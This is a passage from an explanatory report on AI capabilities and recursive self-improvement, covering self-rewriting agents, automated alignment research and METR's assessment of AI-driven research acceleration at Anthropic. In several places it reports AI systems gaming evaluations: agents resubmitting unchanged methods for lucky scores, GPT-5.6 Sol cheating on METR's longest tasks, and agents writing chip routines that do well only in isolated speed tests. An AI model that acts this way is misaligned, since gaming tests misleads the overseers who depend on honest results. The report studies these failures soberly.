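| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 was weakest at storing long-term memories, where it scored zero, as GPT-4 had. The total score makes this look less serious than it is. A lawyer who got full marks for everything else but forgot every client overnight would score 90 and be unable to run a practice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies another limit of the definition, which is that it requires breadth across the ten abilities but doesn't require a system to carry them over to new conditions.

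These scores are now out of date. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it would reason better than GPT-5 about new problems, but better reasoning would not by itself let a model store what it learns.

### Learning after release

A model with fixed weights can still learn during a job from its context, meaning the text and images in its input, including the user's files and the record of its own earlier steps. After the job, it keeps only what the scaffold has saved.

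Models can learn a lot this way. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra invented a compact notation for recording where things were and how they interacted. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added programs for handling combat and moving patrols, and another for checking its predictions against what happened. A fresh copy of the model could presumably use such programs without rediscovering the rules.

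In November, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave nine models five practice runs on each task with a simulated humanoid robot, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. The models could save instructions for themselves before the real test, which changed the room layout and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 scored attempts, but none of the models got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they put only five dishes in the rack in 90 dishwasher trials. A firm grip is harder to describe in written instructions than a plan is. The control software may also partly explain the failures. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, GPT-6 Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and in all 10 with better ones.

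Researchers are also improving what a model can look up. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition, gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done and let it search that history with code. This avoids losing details in a summary, but the model still has to search for the right things. METR's comparison with a new employee applies here too, because much of what people know after six months in a job is never written down.

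Changing a model's weights would let it absorb experience without looking it up, and some ARC Prize contestants do this on a small scale. Faisal attributes part of the year's progress to test-time adaptation, which often means briefly training a model on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve. The best score in the ARC-AGI-2 contest, which uses still patterns instead of games, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. But learning one small puzzle is much easier than building up skills over months without losing old ones. Neural networks tend to lose them, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and none of these results shows that anyone has solved it for a large model in use.

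For now, lasting improvements mostly arrive with new models. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists GPT-6 on 2 September and GPT-6.2 on 17 November, so a company can update its models quickly. But a hospital's working methods get into the next version only if somebody collects material about them and trains the model on it, and people still largely choose that material.

### Which definitions have systems met?

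AI systems have already met some narrow standards. With the Provider Adapter, Astra beat the median successful player's efficiency at ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize had expected to remain a dividing line between humans and AI. But ARC Prize defines AGI much more broadly, as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra meets this definition.

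No system is known to meet the standard in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The results on office work suggest that current systems fall well short, and cost can be an obstacle even where they succeed. ARC Prize scored Astra on at most 110 of the 135 ARC-AGI-3 games, so the best run, at $18,817, cost at least $170 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game, before bonuses.

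The institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The experts answered in spring 2026, before the large gains on ARC-AGI-3, so some might now choose earlier dates.

Like Vinding's definition, this one covers AI research, so general competence as it defines it is unlikely to come long before the ability to build a successor. A system that met the definition might still be unable to build a better successor unaided if choosing what to build was among the 10% of an AI researcher's tasks that the definition leaves out.

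People disagree about weaker standards. OpenAI has long defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted that the puzzle scores don't settle whether Astra meets that definition, and that OpenAI had published no result for it on GDPval, the company's own test of professional work. In November, OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten its predecessor by 6.2 points on a newer version of that test, but a gain over an older model doesn't show that the new model outperforms people.

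Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. "Jagged" fits systems that can master an unfamiliar game but lose track of an expense claim. Whether they can do, or quickly learn, most kinds of cognitive work depends largely on how much of that work resembles the game, which gives clear feedback and shows everything the player needs on the screen.

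## How far can today's systems improve or build other AI systems in tests?

Some parts of AI research give feedback as clear as a game's, but researchers get almost none when deciding, for example, whether a negative result is a discovery or a sign that the experiment was too small. In 2026, an AI system did far better on one scored task than a skilled person does in a working day. But AI agents failed badly at two research projects that nobody could score automatically.

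### Engineering tasks

The first tests of AI research skill used problems that a program can mark. OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) tests agents on 75 past machine-learning competitions, and the best agent at its launch earned at least a bronze medal in about 17% of them. On METR's RE-Bench (2024), agents outscored human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the best agent when both had 32 hours. OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) asks agents to rebuild 20 published papers from scratch, and the best agent at its launch scored 21%. Figures like these go out of date quickly. Anthropic reports that AI systems' scores on a benchmark for reproducing published results rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later.

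The change is even larger on Anthropic's training-code task, in which a model speeds up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. According to Anthropic's posts, collected by the news aggregator PulseAugur, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. At that pace, a 52-fold speedup would take a person 11 to 23 hours, since it is about 5.7 doublings and a fourfold speedup is two. The later doublings are probably harder, and some people might never achieve them.

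A laboratory could not expect to cut its own training costs 52-fold in this way. Its engineers have already spent years tuning the code for their largest runs, while the starting code in the test evidently left a lot of room for improvement. The task counts as step 3, research that people specify, but it mostly requires engineering skill.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's internal tests include debugging research systems, tuning training recipes, running machine-learning experiments and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on an index combining the tests. Outsiders can't run these tests, and the comparison is only with an older model.

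OpenAI also described a practical case in which Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a loosely specified prompt. (Post-training is the training after pretraining that shapes how a model behaves.) The instructions covered settings, the choice of chips, and launching and verifying the run. An OpenAI researcher said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page safety document on the models doesn't mention Sol's contribution, which makes it hard to judge. Luna is also cheaper and weaker than Sol, so Sol was not building its own successor.

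### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent can also apply these engineering skills to itself. Chen, Wang and Qu found in their survey that almost all work in this area uses a fixed outside measure of success. They explain that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make their answers worse when they try.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a paper by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues, replaces the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required with a test. The program keeps an archive of coding agents and repeats four steps:

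1. It picks an agent from the archive.
2. That agent rewrites part of its own code, such as the tool it uses to edit files.
3. The program tests the new agent on coding problems.
4. If the new agent works, it joins the archive, where it can later produce versions of its own.

The best agent's score on a sample of SWE-bench problems rose from 20% to 50%. Only the scaffold changed, while the language model's weights and the rules for keeping the archive and choosing which agent to modify stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that an agent that codes better should also be better at rewriting itself, since that is a coding task. This is plausible, but later research on such agents found that an agent's score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants perform.

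Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used AI research tasks instead of ordinary coding. They work at Weco AI, a company that develops AI research agents. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent improves code for tasks such as training a model, within a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent edits the inner agent's code, and the new version replaces the old one if it scores higher on data the inner agent never sees. The inner agent ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the outer one on Claude Opus 4.7.

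Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. The program accepted seven, which raised the inner agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A version that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

Some of the changes would be familiar to engineers. The original agent nearly always refined its best attempt, while the final one switched between five strategies and regularly tried its best attempt under a different strategy. It also read a short summary of past attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. When one failed case made a faulty scoring script crash on every case, the agent repaired the script instead of exploiting the fault.

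The number of accepted rewrites is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because a program that keeps every rewrite with a higher score will sometimes keep one that scored higher by luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate that if none of 99 proposals contained a real improvement, random variation in the scores would still lead to 4.2 acceptances on average. The three complete runs of AIDE² accepted seven, two and four rewrites, an average of 4.3. The gains may still be real, because the calculation assumes that errors in the scores are independent, and some of AIDE²'s proposals crashed. But the evidence for them has to come from tests that were not used to choose the rewrites.

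Srikanth and colleagues ran four such tests, covering programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting. The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered version on all four. It also cheated less on separate tasks that involved writing fast routines for AI chips. The original agent's routines did well in the isolated speed test but lost much of the gain in real training 55% of the time, compared with 32% for the final agent and 39% for the human-engineered one.

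The weights of both language models stayed fixed during the eight days, as did the tasks, the budgets and the rule for accepting a rewrite. The same human-built agent wrote all the rewrites, so the improved agents never did any of the editing.

Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test to see whether an improved agent would be better at the editing. They put the best agent from the first half of the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built one. Each made three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same inner agent. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent got close to its final grade in about half as many steps, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent made only three runs.

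An AI system did much worse at improving a scaffold when it had no score to work with. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the records of their own agents' failed research attempts and asked it to improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on single examples and added and removed rules, but these changes didn't seem to fix the underlying problems.

### A test for recursion

A self-improving system is recursive only if its improvements make it better at producing further improvements. A rising score doesn't show this. Suppose any improver would add 0.1 to system A and 0.8 to system B, because B has more obvious faults. If the old improver worked on A and the new one on B, the new one would look eight times as good, although the two are equally skilled. A better improver can also get smaller gains because the system it works on is already close to the maximum score.

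Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore propose a swap test:

1. Make two copies of one starting system.
2. Let the old improver work on one copy and the new improver on the other, with the same budget.
3. Test both results on tasks that played no part in the improvement.

If the new improver's copy is better by more than chance would explain, the new improver is better at improving systems than the old one. To show that the process is speeding up, researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations and find that the advantage grows.

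Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies, posted online up to October 2026, that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver and 23 of those reported some relevant comparison, but only four ran a swap test with matched budgets. A language model did the first round of classification and made a fair number of mistakes, but a person who hadn't seen its answers checked all the comparisons between improvers.

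The most common alternative is to run the whole process twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a fixed one, as the Darwin Gödel Machine study did. This comparison shows whether letting the improver change improves results over a run. It doesn't show that the later improver would do better from the same start, because by the end the two improvers are working on different systems. Runs can also be expensive, since each can involve training models or thousands of attempts by agents. This is probably why only 22% of the 90 studies properly tested the results of two or more complete runs.

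The four swap tests give limited support for recursive self-improvement. In one, an improver that had rewritten itself did better than the original with GPT-4 but not with the weaker GPT-3.5. In another, the reported gains appeared in AI judges' ratings but not on two benchmarks that a program could check.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) has the clearest positive result. Starting from the same system with the same budget, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. This is a single comparison on a single system. Both improvers' gains shrank over later rounds, and by the fifth round the original was adding 0.7 points and the updated one 1.4. If the updated improver's gains kept shrinking at the same average rate, all further rounds together would add about 2 more points.

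Each gain was a little over half the size of the one before, which puts k at a little over half. Yudkowsky's threshold requires k to reach 1 before the process can continue without the programmers. The system may have been running out of room to improve on the test, which would make k look lower than it really was. Even so, the best evidence of recursion so far shows gains that shrink. All of this evidence comes from systems whose language model either stayed fixed or changed within limits that people had set.

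### Research that people specify

*ResearchGym* (2026) gives agents the starting code for published research problems and compares their results with those of the human researchers. The best runs sometimes matched or beat the best human method, but they were exceptions. On one problem, the best of three attempts scored 80.4 and the average was 30.75. On several problems, the average score was well below that of the simple method the agents were given to start from. A laboratory can tolerate this unreliability if it can easily tell which run succeeded.

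In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which are agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. One was sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the score before choosing their next idea. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use any test questions.

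The best method for each of the ten behaviours beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner excluded from the results. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

For comparison, 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that the comparison is not direct, because each person submitted one design and never saw how it performed, while the agents could keep revising.

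The agents also made many more attempts, trying about 150 methods for each behaviour while people offered about four. If both sides' ideas came from the same range of quality, the best of the 150 would beat the best of the four 97% of the time, and the agents would win all seven contests about four times in five. The result therefore shows that the agents could test far more ideas than the researchers, not that they had better ones. The model cost roughly $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Being able to test more ideas at a lower cost may be all that matters to a company that wants a method that works.

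In another comparison, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Chen, Wen and Kirchner conclude that the agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. This seems right for a problem where each experiment takes half an hour, since an agent that starts in the wrong direction soon finds out. The result is poor evidence about step 4, because people had already decided which behaviours to fix and how to measure them.

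The study's last experiment comes closest to building a successor. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Opus 4.8 scores 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, and Sonnet 5 scores 156. Trained on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

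A model can therefore do a useful part of the work of training a stronger one. But people had already designed and pretrained Opus 4.8 and given it some initial alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was allowed only to write data. Sonnet 5 was also making Opus 4.8 better behaved, not more capable, and the audit covered only the ten behaviours Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

Alignment research isn't always this easy to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much of it consists of vague tasks where people can't easily tell good work from bad. Automated research on such tasks could contain systematic errors that neither the agents nor the people checking them would notice. The company would then be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't. This could happen even if the agents were honestly trying to help.

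### Research questions without a score

Some developers have tested AI systems on open-ended research by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. One system, The AI Scientist-v2, had one of its three submissions accepted at a 2025 workshop. Reviewing is unreliable, though. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them.

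Automated reviewers are no better a guide to the quality of AI-written papers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) scored papers by AI agents with a system called SAR, presumably the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. Papers by Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 5.45, between the averages for human papers that a leading conference had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59). But the gap between those two averages is only 0.25, about a third of the standard deviation among Claude Code's papers. Because the score barely separates accepted human papers from rejected ones, it can't show that an AI paper is good.

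Kirgis and colleagues used a more demanding test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question from a research paper that was finished but not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote that paper to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

The test used two research questions, each from a paper submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The first was how the characters that a language model can adopt are structured and how well developers can control them. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the data it started with. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for chips, and full web access.

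The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and wrote code that reproduced every result. Apart from one bug in the scaffold, they didn't get stuck on technical errors. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about this expected such errors to stop the agents.

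The paper on characters scored 2 and the one on tables scored 1, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The markers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas, but the agents went wrong at the next stage, when those hypotheses ran into trouble.

The agent working on tables tried six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours, after small tests on artificial data. It then decided that no such detector could work and spent more than 100 hours defending that conclusion. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called the conclusion a "huge leap". The other agent had planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods. It got a mildly encouraging result from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

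Each agent could send its draft to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper. In about fifteen rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same problems as the human markers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but uninteresting. Neither started again with a new approach, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

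This suggests that an AI system can recognise a weak paper before it can write a good one. If so, developers could use AI reviewers to train better researchers. But Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers, both bad, so they couldn't determine whether the reviewer could tell good papers from bad ones or would have rejected any paper.

To check whether the earlier result was due to the model or the scaffold, they repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. Sol did better at finding a suitable set of real data. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on small trials of different hypotheses, and had little left to test its best one properly. Its paper again contributed nothing new.

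Two cases can't establish how often agents would fail, since an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail both times in one out of four such tests. NeurIPS rejects most human papers too, although few would get marks this low from people who know the question so well. The markers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they published most of their records so that others can check their reading of the failures. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research. Several stronger models have come out since, so the study, though good evidence about Opus 4.8, is weaker evidence about the systems of late 2026.

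AI judgment looks better in one of Anthropic's tests. The company took sessions in which a human researcher had made a mistake, showed Claude everything before the mistake, and asked what to do next. According to posts collected by PulseAugur, Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 22% for the 2024 model. But Claude only had to improve on decisions already known to be bad. A fairer test would also include good decisions and count how often Claude would have replaced them with worse ones. Choosing the next step in someone else's project is also much easier than choosing the project.

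### The highest step reached in tests

None of these experiments asked a system to design and train a better successor from beginning to end. METR (2026) came closest to judging that ability when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and did not believe the model would enable fully automated AI research and development. METR based this partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, because Sol's cheating on several of the longest tasks left too little usable data. The table shows the best result for each step, but combines the first two because the tests don't separate them.

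| Step | Shown in a test? | Best evidence | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2. Helping researchers and doing the engineering | Yes | Agents did nearly all the engineering for two six-day research projects (Kirgis and colleagues) | The research question, the budget and one repair to the scaffold |
| 3. Carrying out research that people specify | Yes, if a program can score the result | Agents found training methods that reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) | The problems, the benchmarks and the rules |
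| 4. Choosing the research direction | No | Claude often improved on a researcher's wrong turn (Anthropic), but both open-ended papers failed (Kirgis and colleagues) | The project or the question |
| 5. Designing and training a better successor unaided | No | Sonnet 5 wrote alignment data for a slightly stronger model (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) | The design, the pretraining, the initial alignment training and the audit |

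## How much is AI speeding up its own development inside the companies?

An AI model that can't choose a research direction might still save a laboratory's staff enough work to speed up the whole laboratory. Tests on a handful of projects can't show whether this is happening, because it depends on what thousands of people do with models that are often not yet public. Almost all the evidence came from the companies themselves until late 2026, when Anthropic let METR examine its internal records.

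In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. (A task is well specified when the goal is clear and a program or another model can mark the result.) METR was very unsure of this figure and wrote that it would not be surprised if the true value were nearer 1.3 or 3.

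### What METR saw and what it could publish

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR's list of its sources, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, included about 15 interviews with key staff, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and figures on training, computing power, headcount, code and the cost of running agents. The newest scores came from three models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, so it presumably relied on Anthropic's own measurements of them.

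Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster too.

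That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it means readers have to decide how far to trust METR. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free use of their models. Mowshowitz also says the team had not expected to conclude that there was a substantial acceleration. But METR needs the companies' goodwill to get this kind of access again, and Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic was also about to go public, and investors might welcome evidence that its research is speeding up.

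Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the figure, because much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

### How the index comparison works

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The comparison works roughly as follows:

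1. Each model takes many benchmarks. No single benchmark stays useful for long, because early models fail nearly all of a hard one and later models pass nearly all of an easy one.
2. A statistical procedure gives every model an ability score and every benchmark a difficulty, choosing the numbers that best fit the results. Neighbouring generations of models share some benchmarks, so models from different years end up on one scale.
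3. METR compares how fast the scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before.

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. For example, if they had been rising by 10 points a year, they would then have risen by 19 points a year. The table shows how much the estimate varies.

| Source of the estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier one |
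|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | 1.3 to 3 times |

A ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the claim that progress has doubled depends partly on METR's view of which analysis is best and partly on evidence that outsiders can't see.

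The ratio would also look high if the earlier rate was unusually low, and METR says Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In the example above, raising the earlier rate from 10 points a year to 13.6 would lower the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4, with no change in recent progress. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR sees two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier models may have been more capable than their scores suggested, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison with other companies could be misleading.

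AECI also concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, which reinforcement learning improves most. If Anthropic got better at training for such tasks, its index could rise faster even if its models improved at messier work no faster than before. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy, and when several models get nearly everything right, a few questions decide which one looks stronger. METR lists a possible error in the other direction, because growth in AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

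Much of the evidence for a lasting acceleration comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz, who finds METR's conclusion unsurprising, concedes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models continue the steeper line. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a figure of 1.7, and METR explained that its estimate was higher because it included newer unreleased models. A few points at the end of a line can change its slope considerably, so the next few models could move the estimate either way.

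### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redacted material. This makes the 80% much harder for outsiders to assess than the 1.9. More staff or an unusually good new training method could also have sped up progress, but the published evidence is too thin to show how much either contributed.

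The figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic's pace with its own past, while research acceleration is how much faster capabilities improve than they would without AI help. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, it adds 0.72, and without it the pace would be about 1.18 times the old one. Progress would then be about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI (1.9 divided by 1.18). This conversion is rough, because AI was already helping a little before October 2025 and METR is very unsure of both the 1.9 and the 80%.

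The conversion makes the assessment easier to reconcile with Anthropic's August risk report, which, according to Benzinga (2026), described the company's research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it. A factor of 1.6 would be consistent with that. METR still concluded that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

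Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, and less by working entirely on its own. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Researchers did describe early signs that it might soon be able to.

METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it was not confident about this either.

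### What staff report about themselves

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

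A second reason is that a large gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Suppose AI does half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast, while the other half, which includes waiting for experiments and deciding what the results mean, takes as long as before. The whole job would go only about 1.8 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project, still finds the polls surprisingly close to her own estimate. She thinks, though she is very uncertain, that doubling overall progress would take a tenfold gain in researchers' labour.

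People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. In May 2026, METR argued that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and wording.

In a broader survey METR published the same month, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value if people spend some of the time they save on less important work. On one version of the question, respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. Anthropic's staff use stronger models than most people, so they may have gained more,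 but their gain in value should also be smaller than their gain in speed.

### More code, and what it is worth

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic reported these figures itself and that nobody had audited them.

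The two figures suggest that Claude mostly adds code instead of replacing what people would have written. If Claude wrote 80% of eight times the old amount, people would still be writing 1.6 times as much as before. Some of the extra code may be for tools and experiments nobody would have bothered with before, and it is probably worth less per line. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

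Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the increase in code still implies a substantial gain (Kwa, 2026). Assuming that each line is as good as one written before 2025, he finds that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output in every standard economic model he applies. For example, in a simple model where coding counts for a third of a researcher's output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output (the cube root of 8 is 2). If coding counts for half, output rises by a factor of about 2.8. But if much of the new code is padding or a convenience, the true gain is smaller. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

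More code also means more work for the people who check it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude's output grew. A company could remove the bottleneck by letting AI review the code too, but its staff would then know less about the code they merged.

The code share therefore doesn't measure how far research has been automated. AI could write all of a company's code while people still planned every experiment. Anthropic's data on how often Claude completes coding tasks successfully are more informative. On the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

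### Which work does AI lead?

In its R&D Automation Index of September 2026, Anthropic rated its own research, including much more than code, on Epoch AI's scale. By this measure, the share of the work that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. Models might overlook the kinds of mistakes they make themselves, or accept a confident account of finished work without checking it. The jump from under 1% to 26% also depends on where the scale sets the threshold for "leads". If many tasks were just below it in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all above it by August. Human raters could check Claude's ratings by scoring a sample of the same work without seeing those ratings.

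Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extended the trend in Anthropic's data. Mowshowitz quotes him as finding that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. This is a long projection from about six months of growth. The work that Claude led first was probably easier to hand over than what remains, and choosing a research direction may be among the last tasks to be handed over.

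OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself.

The intern still needed a lot of help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Because this figure excludes failures, the share of all attempts that succeeded without help must be even lower. If agents succeeded on 80% of their attempts, for example, fewer than 40% of all attempts would have succeeded without intervention. The figure also doesn't measure how much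 of the researchers' time the agents saved, since an intervention might be a single sentence or an hour's work. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Doubts from before METR's report

Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, questioned whether AI was speeding up research at all in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September. He interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing no improvement. But GPT-5.6 Sol had clearly beaten its predecessor on OpenAI's internal index of research tests, so the answer depends partly on which tests one uses. Naam wrote before METR published its assessment, which covered a different company and included models he could not have known about.

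His objection is compatible with much of what METR found. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and it was unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader, messier ones. Benchmark scores could rise twice as fast as before while models hardly improved at real research projects. But if AI is already speeding up progress on benchmarks, it must be doing useful work for the people behind that progress, even if it couldn't run one of their projects.

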